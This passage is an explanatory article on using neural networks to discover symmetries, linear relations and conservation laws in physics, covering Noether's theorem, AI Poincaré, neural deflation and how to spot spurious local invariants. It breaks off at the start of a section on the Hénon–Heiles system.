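# Neural networks as tools for finding symmetries, linear relations and conservation laws in mathematics and physics

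## What is hidden structure in data, and how can a neural network show it?

Hidden structure in data is a rule that holds throughout the data but isn't stated in them. For example, a table of a planet's nightly positions has no column for energy, but one combination of the planet's speed and its distance from the sun has the same value in every row. Such rules include symmetries, which are transformations that leave something unchanged, and equations that relate some numbers in a data set to others. For most of the history of science, people found these rules with pen and paper. Mathematicians and physicists now also train neural networks, the adjustable functions behind most current artificial intelligence, on their data and then try to work out what rule the network has learned.

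### Networks, training and held-out data

A function turns an input into an output. The function f(x) = wx + b has two adjustable numbers, w and b, and fitting a straight line to data means choosing their values. A neural network is also a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, but it has many more of them. It consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, such as one that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The outputs of each layer become the inputs to the next. Without the curve, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a constant, and it could fit only straight lines and flat planes.

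Training sets a network's weights, which start at random values, using examples that each pair an input with its correct answer. A formula called the loss adds up the errors, usually as squared differences between the network's outputs and the correct answers. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Because the starting weights are random, two runs on the same data generally produce different functions. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the basic object of study is the whole collection of possible networks rather than any single one. A pattern that appears in only one of several networks trained on the same data is therefore probably an accident of that run.

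Halverson restates Cybenko's theorem that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units. The theorem does not give the number of units needed or guarantee that training will find weights that work.

A function flexible enough to fit anything can also fit the training examples without capturing anything beyond them. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, take the look-up table as the extreme case. It stores every training example and makes no errors on them, but it has no predictive power for anything else. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the network on these held-out data. Good results there mean only that the network has captured some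 regularity that the training and test examples share. Gambhir and colleagues stress that a model generalises only with respect to a particular data set or group of data sets. For example, a network trained and tested on pendulum swings of up to ten degrees has not been tested on swings of ninety degrees.

### Symmetries, generators and conserved quantities

An equilateral triangle looks the same after a 120-degree turn about its centre. The turn is a symmetry of the triangle, a transformation that leaves it unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) traces how the notion spread from figures to mathematical expressions such as equations of motion. Replacing x with −x is a symmetry of the function x², since both give the same value. A data set has a symmetry if a transformation leaves its distribution unchanged, as rotation does for a collection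 of galaxy photographs that shows every orientation equally often. A differential equation fixes how fast a quantity changes, and *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) defines its continuous symmetries as the continuous transformations that map solutions to solutions.

Laws and states can have different symmetries, and *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel, 2019) starts from this distinction. The gravity of a round star favours no direction, but a planet's elongated orbit around it has a particular orientation. This matters when learning from data because data record states, so a single orbit shows a network very little of the law's symmetry.

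The triangle has six symmetries: two rotations, three reflections, and the transformation that does nothing. Performing any two in succession gives one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. These two properties make the collection a group. The mathematician Emmy Noether defined a group of transformations this way in *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918). The triangle's group is discrete because no rotation between 0 and 120 degrees is a symmetry. A circle looks the same after a rotation by any angle, so its rotations form a continuous group. Mathematicians call smooth groups of this kind Lie groups, after Sophus Lie, and Quanta Magazine's *What Are Lie Groups?* (2025) dates them to the early 1870s.

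The rotations of a plane form a continuous group, in which a rotation of any size can be built by repeating a very small one. This infinitesimal step is called the generator. A clockwise rotation by a tiny angle a moves the point (x, y) to (x + ay, y − ax), and its generator can be written as the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). These four numbers describe every rotation of the plane, so a search for a continuous symmetry can become a search for a few numbers.

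A conserved quantity is a function of a system's state that stays constant as the system evolves, such as the total momentum of two colliding billiard balls. If C is conserved, then so is any function of it, such as C² or 5C + 1. A count of conserved quantities should therefore include only those that can't be computed from the others.

A linear relation is an equation in which a sum of several numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight, equals zero. For example, any three consecutive terms a, b, c in the sequence 2, 5, 8, 11 satisfy a − 2b + c = 0, where the weights are 1, −2 and 1.

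### One example by hand

Take a weight on a frictionless spring, the system that physicists call the harmonic oscillator. Let x be its displacement from rest and p its momentum, in units where the mass and the stiffness of the spring both equal 1. The pair (x, p) is the state, and it obeys

x' = p,  p' = −x,

where the dash stands for the rate of change. Momentum equals velocity when the mass is 1, which gives the left-hand equation, and the right-hand one expresses the pull of the spring back towards rest. The rate of change of x² + p² follows from school calculus:

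(x² + p²)' = 2xx' + 2pp' = 2xp − 2px = 0.

The quantity x² + p² is constant, and half of it is the energy. A weight that starts at x = 3, p = 4 has the value 25, and a quarter of a cycle later, at x = 4, p = −3, it still has 25. Plotted with x across and p upwards, the state moves clockwise around a circle.

Now rotate the sheet through an angle a, which gives new coordinates

X = x cos a + p sin a,  P = −x sin a + p cos a.

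Their rates of change are X' = p cos a − x sin a = P and P' = −p sin a − x cos a = −X, so the rotated state obeys the same two equations as the original. Every rotation of the (x, p) plane therefore turns solutions into solutions, which makes it a symmetry. The weight itself still moves along a line, and the rotation mixes its position with its momentum. A rotation by a tiny angle a takes the state to (x + ap, p − ax), which is also where the state moves in a tiny time a. Rotating the plane by a has the same effect as letting the system run for a units of time.

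### Noether's theorem and its limits

The same system has both a constant and a continuous family of symmetries, and Noether proved in 1918 that the two are connected. Kosmann-Schwarzbach (2020) recounts in *The Noether Theorems in Context* that Felix Klein and David Hilbert had invited her to Göttingen to help with the mathematics of Einstein's new theory of gravity, particularly the status of energy in it.

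Noether's theorem concerns systems whose equations of motion come from an action. The action is a single number for a whole path, found by integrating a function of position and velocity over time. For the oscillator, that function is ½x'² − ½x², the kinetic minus the potential energy. The system takes a path for which small changes leave the action the same to first order, and the equations of motion follow from this requirement. If a continuous group of transformations leaves the action unchanged, there is a conserved quantity for each independent parameter of the group. Shifts in space give momentum, shifts in time give energy, and rotations give angular momentum.

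The conserved quantities in Noether's theorem stay constant only along paths that satisfy the equations of motion, as Kosmann-Schwarzbach's account of the proof shows. Noether noted that these quantities may depend on each other non-linearly, so there may be fewer independent quantities than symmetry parameters. According to *Noether Symmetries, Dynamical Constants of Motion, and Spectrum Generating Algebras* (2021), the theorem still holds if the action changes by a total time derivative, a term that depends only on the end points of the path. The theorem also has a converse, which derives symmetries from conserved quantities.

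*Noether's razor* (2024) states the link between symmetries and conserved quantities compactly for systems described by positions and momenta. The energy is a function H of the state. Any other function O of the state generates a flow, in which x changes at the rate ∂O/∂p and p at the rate −∂O/∂x. O is constant in time exactly when its flow is a symmetry of H, meaning that H is constant along it. For example, O = ½(x² + p²) generates the flow x' = p, p' = −x, which is the rotation from before. H does not change under this rotation, so O is conserved.

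Noether's theorem does not cover discrete symmetries, because its proof begins with an infinitesimal transformation and a discrete group contains none. *Can anything from Noether's theorem be salvaged for discrete dynamical systems?* (2011) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Quarter turns of the grid leave the rule unchanged, but the theorem does not give a corresponding conserved angular momentum. In quantum mechanics, however, discrete symmetries can give conserved quantities. *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014) lists parity, which corresponds to mirror reflection, as an example.

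Noether's theorem also does not cover systems without an action. If we add friction to the spring, the equation for momentum becomes p' = −x − cp, where c is a positive number. The equations stay the same over time, so shifts in time are still a symmetry, but x² + p² now changes at the rate −2cp² and decays. No action of the usual form, kinetic minus potential energy, produces these equations, so the theorem does not apply to them. Systems without an action can still have conserved quantities. For example, when a chemical reaction turns one molecule of A into one of B, the total amount of A and B stays constant.

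A network that finds a symmetry in data has not necessarily found a conservation law, because a symmetry of an equation may not be a symmetry of its action. For example, doubling both x and p turns any solution of the frictionless oscillator into another solution, but it multiplies the action by four, so no conserved quantity follows from this symmetry.

### Where the structure can show

Suppose somebody trains networks on recorded states of the oscillator. The regularity can come to light in three places.

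One place a network can show hidden structure is a component that the designer built to hold it. For example, the designer might train a network with a single output F(x, p) to give the same value all along one trajectory and different values on different trajectories. Or the designer might leave four entries in a matrix blank and train them to be the generator of a symmetry. The designer could also force the data through one or two latent variables, which are numbers the network computes internally, in the hope that they come to represent something meaningful. In each case the designer provides the component, so only what training puts into it can count as a finding.

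The regularity can also appear in the network's outputs, where we can test for it without examining the network's internals. An ordinary network that predicts the state one time unit ahead has no part designed to represent a symmetry, but we can rotate the input by 30 degrees and check whether the prediction also rotates by 30 degrees. If the prediction rotates with the input for many states and angles, the network's function has the symmetry, at least approximately and in the region tested.

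The remaining option is to look inside the network. The simplest possible network has four weights and no nonlinear function. If it is trained perfectly to predict the state 0.1 time units ahead, its weights are 0.995, 0.0998, −0.0998 and 0.995. These are the cosine and sine of 0.1, and a reader who knows some trigonometry will recognise a rotation. In a large network, the same map may be spread over thousands of weights that no one would recognise. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) rate linear regression, which is equivalent to the four-weight network, 5 out of 5 for interpretability and neural networks 1. Researchers can still train a probe, a small model that tries to estimate a chosen quantity such as x² + p² from the network's internal activity. Gambhir and colleagues warn that a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the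 quantity, and that a failed one may only reflect bad training of the probe. Working out the entire method a network uses is harder still.

Structure that a designer built into a network is easy to mistake for structure the network found in the data. A network that receives only x² + p², and never x and p separately, will give outputs that do not change under rotation, whatever the data. This invariance is not a discovery about the data, although good held-out accuracy would show that the restriction did little harm. Gambhir and colleagues call structure that a designer embeds in a model "intrinsic" and analysis after training "post-hoc". *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* distinguishes its own approach, which recovers symmetries from trajectories, from methods that impose a known invariance to narrow the choice of equations.

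### Predict, extract, verify

Halverson treats a trained network as a source of candidate patterns, which a scientist then tries to state precisely and prove.

In the first method, researchers train a network to predict one thing from another and compare its accuracy on held-out data with that of a sensible guess. If the network does much better than guessing, the inputs carry information about the output, so there is structure to look for. If it does not, there may still be structure, because training can fail to find good weights even when they exist.

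Accuracy does not reveal the rule, so the next step is to extract it. A common start is attribution, also called saliency, which scores each input by its influence on the output. The usual score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Imagine a network that has learned to output x² + p² from three inputs: x, p and the room temperature, which is irrelevant. At x = 3, p = 4 the gradients are 6, 8 and 0, which correctly marks temperature as irrelevant. At x = 0, p = 5 they are 0, 10 and 0, so x looks irrelevant too, because x² is flat there. Averaging the size of the gradient over many examples fixes this. Gambhir and colleagues name faults that are harder to fix, namely that saliency measures the model's sensitivity rather than causation and captures only the linear part of a relationship. Another score, the Shapley value, is the average change an input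 makes to the output when the inputs are added in every possible order. It would give x a nonzero score even at x = 0, because it compares x² with its average over the data.

Attribution shortens the list of inputs but does not give a formula. The aim is usually a closed form, a finite formula built from standard operations and functions, such as x² + p². A network is technically a finite formula too, but it has thousands of terms, so people also want one short enough to reason with. They may guess it or have a program search for it, which is called symbolic regression. Wetzel and colleagues observe that it is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept we already have in mind, but usually very difficult to find a new one without any initial idea. For the oscillator, someone who had already thought of x² + p² would know to plot the network's output F against it. If the points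 fall on a single curve, F is some function of x² + p².

The last step is to verify the formula, which in mathematics means proving it. In physics it may mean deriving the formula from known equations, as in the one-line calculation for the spring, or testing it on new measurements where no equations are known. Good numerical agreement cannot replace this step. With friction of c = 0.001, for example, x² + p² falls by about 0.6 per cent per cycle, so a network with errors of one per cent, trained on single cycles, could easily misidentify it as constant.

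## How can a network find out what a system conserves?

One line of calculus confirmed that x² + p² is constant for the spring, but somebody had to think of x² + p² first. With an unfamiliar system, researchers may not know which formula to check or even how many conserved quantities exist. How they can search for them depends on what they already know. *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants* (Liu, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an experimentalist, who has only recordings of the system, from a computationalist, who knows its equations, and a theorist, who knows the equations and can also guess which terms the formula contains. Neural networks are mainly useful to the experimentalist and the computationalist.

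### Counting conserved quantities from a trajectory

The oscillator's state (x, p) is a point in a plane, but it stays on a circle, which is one-dimensional. In general, each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension from the region that a trajectory can reach. If the state has N numbers and the trajectory fills a surface of dimension s, there are N − s independent conserved quantities. A planet moving in a plane has N = 4 (two coordinates and two velocities), and its orbit is a closed curve, so it has 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the orbit's long axis.

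*AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) applies this subtraction using recorded states and no equations. The difficulty is measuring the dimension of a surface from scattered points, because the result depends on the scale. If the points lie on a circle, for example, there is only noise and empty space between them at very small scales, while at large scales the circle extends in two directions, like a disc. At scales in between, a piece of the circle looks like a short straight line, which has the correct dimension of one.

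The program first rescales the data to have the same spread in every direction. If some weighted sum of the variables hardly varies, the program records that sum as a conserved quantity and removes that direction. Next, it takes recorded states x, adds random noise of typical size L to get displaced states y, and trains a network to recover x from y by minimizing the average squared distance between the network's output and x. Many points on the trajectory could have led to the same y, so the network can't recover x exactly and at best outputs roughly the nearest point on the trajectory. This undoes the part of the noise that pushed the state off the surface containing the trajectory, but not the part that moved it along that surface.

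After training, the program starts from one recorded state and repeats the displacement and correction 10,000 times. Suppose this state is (1, 0) on the oscillator's circle, where the circle runs vertically. The corrected points spread up and down but hardly at all from left to right. The program measures the spread in each direction with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. One direction has almost no spread, so there is one conserved quantity. Liu and Tegmark counted a direction as having almost no spread if its share of the variance was less than a tenth of what it would be if the points spread equally in all directions. They trained a separate network for each L, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the counts were clearest around L = 0.1.

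| System | Numbers in the state | Count | Conserved quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic oscillator | 2 | 1 | Energy |
| Planet orbiting a star | 4 | 3 | Energy, angular momentum, direction of the long axis |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | Energy |
| Charged particle in a magnetic trap | 4 | 1 | Energy |
| Three bodies attracting each other in a plane | 12 | 6 | Energy, angular momentum, momentum (2), position of the centre of mass (2) |

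All five counts match the known answers. They were also correct when calculated from each of 100 random points on each trajectory. Four of the six conserved quantities in the three-body problem are weighted sums, which the program found while rescaling, so it needed the network for only the other two.

The number of conserved quantities found from a single trajectory may not hold for the system in general. In the journal version, Liu and Tegmark (2021), *Machine Learning Conservation Laws from Trajectories*, the three bodies have equal masses and start with no vertical velocity and horizontal velocities of 35, −255 and 220. These add up to zero, so the centre of mass stays still. With almost any other velocities it would drift, and its position would not be conserved. The count for the double pendulum also depends on how it starts. When released at about 65 degrees, the pendulum repeats the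 same motion, so its trajectory is a closed curve and the count is three. For small swings the count is two, because the pendulum behaves like two separate oscillators that each nearly conserve their own energy.

Liu and Tegmark used this sensitivity to study a slight change in the gravity acting on the planet, from 1/r² to 1/r²⁺ᵋ, which makes the long axis of the orbit turn slowly. Their method detected that the direction of the axis stops being conserved after roughly 1/ε orbits.

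The method also assumes that the trajectory eventually comes close to every state that the conserved quantities allow. If it doesn't, the surface looks too small and the method counts too many conserved quantities.

### Learning a quantity from recordings

AI Poincaré gives the number of conserved quantities but not their values. Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering invariants via machine learning*, trained a network called ConservNet to output the value of a conserved quantity, F, for any state. A conserved quantity has zero variance within each trajectory, but so does any constant function, such as F = 7. A network trained only to minimize this variance can therefore settle on a constant without learning anything about the system.

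Ha and Jeong therefore added a term that requires F to vary once noise has pushed the states off their trajectory:

loss = Var F(x) + |Q − Var F(x + noise)|,

summed over trajectories, with Q = 1. A constant now costs 1 per trajectory, because its variance is zero with or without noise. For the oscillator, a suitable multiple of x² + p² brings the loss on a trajectory to zero, because it is constant on the circle and changes off it.

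Ha and Jeong trained their network on 2,000 states from each of several simulated systems, including a predator–prey model and a planet. Its output closely followed the true conserved quantity in each. However, one network finds only one quantity. For the planet, it learned the angular momentum, and it learned the energy only when they controlled for angular momentum in the data.

They also used measurements of a real double pendulum, with 654 states from 6.54 seconds of one swing. The output stayed nearly constant over the next 1.64 seconds of held-out data, but not when they added noise to the states. Because of friction, the pendulum's energy is not exactly conserved, and a single swing contains little information about how F should change from one energy to another. A map of F resembled the textbook energy but was incomplete away from the data. Their comparison method, a Siamese network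 trained to judge whether two states belong to the same trajectory, could not use these data because it needs at least two trajectories.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Recorded trajectories can be enough to find conserved quantities, even without a network. Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2023), in *Discovering conservation laws using optimal transport and manifold learning*, treat each trajectory as a cloud of points and ignore the order in which the system visited them. Two clouds should cover the same surface in the same way if their trajectories share the same values of all conserved quantities, and the clouds differ if any of those values do.

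To measure the difference, the method finds the way of moving one cloud onto the other that minimises the average squared distance the points travel. The square root of this minimum is the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure from optimal transport theory. The oscillator's clouds are circles, and the best plan moves every point straight outwards or inwards, so circles of radius 3 and 5 are a distance of 2 apart.

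Calculating this for every pair of trajectories gives a table of distances. A second technique, the diffusion map, turns the table into coordinates, so that trajectories with similar clouds get similar coordinates. The number of coordinates needed is an estimate of the number of conserved quantities. The oscillator needs one, because its circles differ only in size. Lu and colleagues derived the exact formula for this coordinate, cos(π√(E/E₀)), where E is the energy and E₀ the largest energy in the data. It falls steadily from 1 to −1 as E rises from 0 to E₀, so it is the energy on a different scale.

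In a simulation with 200 trajectories, the computed coordinate matched this formula almost perfectly (R² = 0.9995), and nearly as well when the data contained only positions (R² = 0.9961). For a pendulum with strong noise added, the coordinate still ranked the trajectories by energy almost without error (rank correlation 0.998).

For the planet, the method found all three quantities, but angular momentum appeared only in the sixth coordinate. Changes in the orbit's size and direction move the points further than changes in angular momentum do, so they affect the distances more. The third, fourth and fifth coordinates repeated information from the first two, and the program needed a separate score to discard them.

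The preprint by Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022), which has the same title, includes a case in which this score gives the wrong number. A simulated chemical system settles into an oscillating pattern on a ring, and the position of the pattern is conserved. A position on a ring is an angle, which takes two coordinates to represent continuously, so the score indicated two conserved quantities instead of one. Plotting the two coordinates against each other gave a circle, which showed that there was only one conserved quantity.

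Unlike AI Poincaré, this method detects only conserved quantities whose values differ between trajectories. If the three bodies had zero total momentum in every recording, the method would not detect momentum as a conserved quantity.

### Learning quantities from equations

Anyone who knows a system's equations can test a candidate H without any recordings. Let z be the state and f(z) its velocity according to the equations. The gradient ∇H lists how fast H changes with each number in the state. The rate at which H changes in time is ∇H · f, the sum of the products of matching entries of ∇H and f. H is conserved exactly when this rate is zero at every state, which means that its gradient is perpendicular to the motion. At x = 3, p = 4, the oscillator moves in the direction (4, −3) and the gradient of x² + p² is (6, 8), so the products are 24 and −24, which add to zero.

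A network can represent H, and a natural loss is the average of (∇H · f)² over many randomly chosen states. A constant defeats this loss as well, because its gradient is zero everywhere. Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, scale both vectors to length 1:

ℓ(H) = average of (∇H/|∇H| · f/|f|)².

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and the motion. The scaling is meant to keep the loss the same when H is multiplied by a nonzero number. It also rules out a constant H, because its gradient is zero and has no direction.

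The scaling doesn't prevent repetition, because any function of x² + p² also satisfies the condition. When Liu and colleagues trained networks from different random starts, the results were often highly correlated. They therefore trained several networks together and penalised overlap between their gradients:

total loss = average of ℓ(Hᵢ) + λ × average of (∇Hᵢ/|∇Hᵢ| · ∇Hⱼ/|∇Hⱼ|)²,

where the second average runs over all pairs of networks and λ = 0.02. They used as many networks as there are numbers in the state, which is always more than the number of independent conserved quantities.

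Too large a λ would push a network into learning something that isn't conserved. The oscillator has only one conserved quantity, but two networks are trained on it. If both learn the energy, the conservation loss is zero and the overlap adds λ to the total loss. If the second network's gradient is instead perpendicular to the first's, the overlap is zero, but that gradient points along the motion and the average conservation loss is ½. The total loss is therefore lower when both networks learn the energy, as long as λ is below ½.

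The next step is to use gradients to count how many of the learned quantities are functionally independent, meaning that none can be computed from the others. If H₂ is a function of H₁, their gradients lie along the same line. At x = 3, p = 4, for example, x² + p² has the gradient (6, 8) and its square has the gradient (300, 400). If one quantity is a function of several others, its gradient is a weighted sum of theirs. Liu and colleagues place all the gradients at a state side by side in a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of columns left after discarding any that are weighted sums of the rest. The highest rank over many states is the number of independent quantities. Trained networks are never exact, so the test ignores directions that contribute less than one per cent of the variance.

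This procedure gave the expected count for a planet (three) and for three bodies of equal mass (four). For a weight that oscillates in two directions at different frequencies, it gave three, although Liu had expected two. The energies of the two motions are the obvious conserved quantities, and angular momentum is not conserved. Three is correct, because when the second motion is twice as fast as the first, y(x² − p²) + xpq is also constant, where (x, y) is the weight's position and (p, q) is its momentum. The result corrected Liu's expectation, but specialists already knew that a third quantity exists when the frequencies are in a ratio of whole numbers.

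The number of conserved quantities found for three bodies depended heavily on the form the designers chose for H. In a small enough region of ordinary motion, a system with s numbers in its state has s − 1 conserved quantities, because s − 1 numbers are enough to label the neighbouring trajectories, and these labels stay constant along each trajectory. The three-body state has 12 numbers, and unrestricted networks found 11 conserved quantities. Many such local quantities can't be extended smoothly to all states. Liu and colleagues obtained the four that physicists recognise by requiring H to be a sum of one term for each body and one for each distance between two bodies, and the networks then learned the terms.

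Networks tend to learn smooth functions, which also affects what they find. An oscillator with friction has a conserved quantity of the local kind, which stays constant along each inward spiral but changes ever more rapidly between spirals near the centre. The network's loss was close to zero when friction was very weak or very strong, and highest in between. With weak friction, the network had learned √(x² + p²), which decays slowly and is only approximately conserved. *From Data to Laws* (2026) lists susceptibility to false laws among the main limitations of existing methods.

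### Finding quantities one at a time

Zhu, Zhang and Kevrekidis (2023), in *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation*, object to the overlap penalty in AI Poincaré 2.0 because the gradients of independent quantities must point in different directions but needn't be perpendicular. For a weight that oscillates in two directions at the same frequency, with position (x, y) and momentum (p, q), the energy of the motion along x, ½(x² + p²), and the angular momentum, xq − yp, are independent. The dot product of their gradients is xq − yp, so the penalty is positive for almost every state even though both quantities are correct. This makes the loss a poor guide to whether the networks have found the right answer.

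In neural deflation, the researchers train the first network to minimise the conservation loss alone, then freeze its weights. For each later network, the loss is a fraction. The numerator measures how badly the candidate quantity violates conservation, and the denominator measures how much of its gradient remains after removing any combination of the earlier gradients. If the candidate is a function of earlier quantities, almost nothing remains, and dividing by a number near zero turns even small errors into a large loss. If it is independent, the denominator is positive and the loss can fall to zero, whatever the angle between the gradients. The researchers add networks until the loss on held-out states jumps by several orders of magnitude. The number of networks before the jump is the method's count of independent conserved quantities.

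For systems with an energy function, the numerator has another term, which requires each quantity to stay constant along the flows that the others generate. If the state has N numbers, at most N/2 independent quantities can meet this requirement. A system that reaches this maximum is integrable, which means roughly that its motion is regular and solvable. For the weight with equal frequencies, deflation finds two quantities and AI Poincaré 2.0 finds three. Both counts are correct, because deflation counts only quantities that meet this extra requirement.

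Zhu and colleagues tested chains of 5 to 10 particles. For the Toda lattice, which is integrable, the loss jumped once the number of quantities found matched the number of particles, though not always sharply. The Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chain is not integrable and has two conserved quantities, energy and total momentum, but deflation found only one. The review *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) credits deflation with consistently recovering complete sets, but it did not do so for this chain.

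Their three-body result is also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues found six conserved quantities by deflation, as many as the system would have if it were integrable, but the three-body problem is a classic non-integrable system. They probably found six because they drew the positions at random between −1,000 and 1,000. At such distances the bodies may hardly attract each other, so each of the three nearly conserves both components of its own momentum, giving six nearly conserved quantities.

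*Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (2024) adapts the method to recorded trajectories. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) applies it to nested regions of state space to separate locally conserved quantities from globally conserved ones.

### When linear algebra is enough

Suppose a theorist suspects that the oscillator conserves some combination of squares and products:

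H = ax² + bxp + cp².

The entries of its gradient are 2ax + bp and bx + 2cp, and the motion is (p, −x). The condition ∇H · f = 0 becomes

(2ax + bp)p − (bx + 2cp)x = 2(a − c)xp + b(p² − x²) = 0.

This must hold at every state. At x = 1, p = 0 it gives b = 0, and at x = 1, p = 1 it gives a = c, so the only solutions are multiples of x² + p². No training was needed because the unknowns a, b and c appear only in linear equations.

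The Sparse Invariant Detector, introduced by Liu, Sturm and colleagues, does the same for larger systems. The user supplies the equations and a list of possible terms, such as all products of up to three variables. The program calculates how fast each term changes at many random states. Each state gives one linear equation for the unknown weights, and the program solves these equations together. It then recombines the solutions to make as many weights as possible zero, so the formulas are easier to read. Finally, it removes dependent solutions using the gradient test from AI Poincaré 2.0. With terms up to the fourth power, for example, the oscillator yields both x² + p² and its square, and the program keeps the simpler one.

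Liu and colleagues applied the program to a small piece of ideal fluid, which they modelled as a tetrahedron whose corners move freely as long as its volume stays fixed. Experts had found 12 conserved quantities by hand and didn't know whether there were more. The program found 14. The two new ones are components of the angular momentum about the tetrahedron's centre of mass. This equals L − R × P, where L is the total angular momentum, P is the momentum, × is the vector product and R is the position of the centre of mass. It can't be calculated from L and P alone because R changes. However, R × P is perpendicular to P, so the component along P is the same as that of L. This fixes the third component once the other two are known, so only two are new.

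The other discovery came from a simplified model of how ozone forms in polluted air, with 11 chemical species and 10 reactions. Experts knew of two conserved quantities, the numbers of carbon and nitrogen atoms. The program found a third, a weighted sum of all 11 concentrations. This sum varied by less than 0.1 per cent in 995 of 1,000 simulated runs, while carbon and nitrogen were constant to about one part in a hundred billion. Liu and colleagues did not explain why the sum stays nearly constant or establish whether it is exactly conserved.

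The third quantity probably results from the ratio between two reaction rates, and would change or disappear if that ratio changed. Liu and colleagues note that the weights balance in eight of the model's ten reactions. For example, when sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide (weight 1) into nitric oxide (−5) and an oxygen atom (6), the sum doesn't change. The other two reactions both break up formaldehyde. One raises the sum by 12 per molecule and the other lowers it by about 8.21. Their rate constants in the paper's example are 0.015 and 0.022, so their effects are 0.180 and −0.181, which almost cancel.

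The program finds all the conserved quantities that can be built from the listed terms, and only those. In a model of three competing species that conserves x + y + z and xyz, it missed xyz when the list stopped at products of two variables. A planet's energy contains 1/r, which no list of powers of the coordinates and velocities includes. A theorist who suspects 1/r can add it to the list, but a network can approximate it without anyone having proposed it. The network is less reliable, however, because training can stop at a poor solution, so failing to find another quantity doesn't prove that none exists.

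## How can one tell a real conservation law from an artefact of training?

A network can miss a real conserved quantity or identify a false one. A low loss means only that the network's output hardly changes over time for the states and durations covered by the data. The output may vary for other states, and a drift too small to notice in a short recording can add up over a longer one.

### Laws that hold only in a small region

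The flow-box theorem explains why false laws are so easy to find. It concerns any system with smooth equations whose state has n numbers. Around any state at which the system is moving, there is a small region with coordinates y₁, …, yₙ in which the motion becomes

y₁' = 1,  y₂' = 0,  …,  yₙ' = 0.

In these coordinates the trajectories are parallel straight lines, and the n − 1 coordinates that don't change are independent conserved quantities. This is why unrestricted networks found 11 of them for three bodies, whose state takes 12 numbers to describe. The theorem assumes nothing about energy or symmetry, so finding n − 1 quantities in a small region shows nothing special about the system. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the region.

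*From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* gives the example of a point that moves directly away from the origin, with x' = x and y' = y. The point stays on one ray, so y/x is constant wherever x isn't zero. But all the rays meet at the origin, so a function that is continuous on the whole plane and constant along each ray must have the same value everywhere.

### The damped oscillator

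A spring with friction obeys x' = p and p' = −x − cp. If c is between 0 and 2, every trajectory spirals in to the origin. Suppose that F is continuous and constant along each trajectory. Since every trajectory approaches the origin, continuity forces F to equal F(0, 0) on all of them. F is therefore the same everywhere and gives no information about the motion.

There is nevertheless an exact local invariant. Let ω = √(1 − c²/4) and use the coordinates X = ωx and Y = p + cx/2. Their rates of change are

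X' = −(c/2)X + ωY,  Y' = −(c/2)Y − ωX.

The first term in each equation pulls the point straight towards the origin, and the second turns it clockwise. The distance R from the origin and the angle θ therefore obey (ln R)' = −c/2 and θ' = −ω, and the quantity

C = ln R − (c/2ω)θ

changes at the rate −c/2 + c/2 = 0. Zimmer (2024), in *Constants of Motion for Conserved and Non-conserved Dynamics*, derives twice this quantity and checks it against the exact solution.

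C stays constant only if the angle θ keeps decreasing past each full turn, but the state (x, p) fixes θ only up to whole turns. Zimmer adds a counter that goes up by one whenever the trajectory crosses a fixed line. This counter isn't part of the state, so C is a function of the state only on a patch that doesn't surround the origin, such as the half-plane x > 0. There C is smooth and stays constant during each visit. But in Zimmer's plotted example, where c = 0.2, ln R falls by 0.63 per turn, so C is 0.63 lower on the next visit. A network trained on the equations at states in this patch could learn C perfectly, and only a recording of several turns would show that C changes between visits.

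Kartashova and Bustamante (2010), in *Resonance clustering in wave turbulent regimes*, give an equivalent formula, note that it isn't globally defined, and propose a school experiment to check it. A detector measures the speed of a damped pendulum each time it passes its lowest point. If the quantity is conserved, each speed is a fixed fraction of the previous one (73 per cent for c = 0.2). The experimenter numbers the passes, which provides the count missing from the pendulum's state.

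Taking the cosine of 2ωC/c removes the need to count full turns, because a full turn leaves the cosine unchanged. In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, Liu and colleagues plotted a function of this kind, which forms spiral stripes. For c = 0.2, the function runs through all its values each time R shrinks by about half, which happens infinitely often on the way to the origin. For c = 0.02, a 6 per cent change in R is enough. They note that once measurement error is larger than the width of a stripe, measuring the quantity gives essentially no information about the future.

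The same can happen without friction. For a weight that oscillates in two directions, the third conserved quantity is smooth only if the frequencies are in a simple ratio. If the ratio is irrational, this quantity is discontinuous everywhere. The average conservation loss of Liu and colleagues' networks rose from 0.00008 for equal frequencies to 0.001 for a ratio of 17 to 23.

Zimmer interprets the damped oscillator's constant as a sign that the oscillator and its surroundings together conserve energy. This explanation is unnecessary, because the flow-box theorem guarantees a local constant for any smooth system in motion, whether or not energy is conserved.

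### Quantities that drift slowly

An integrable system has many conserved quantities, which make its motion regular. A slight change to the system can make some of those quantities drift slowly. It can also make the motion chaotic, so that tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially.

The Hénon–Heiles system, a simplified model of a star moving through a galaxy, shows how slow the drift can be. A star with position (x, y) and momentum (p, q) has the energy

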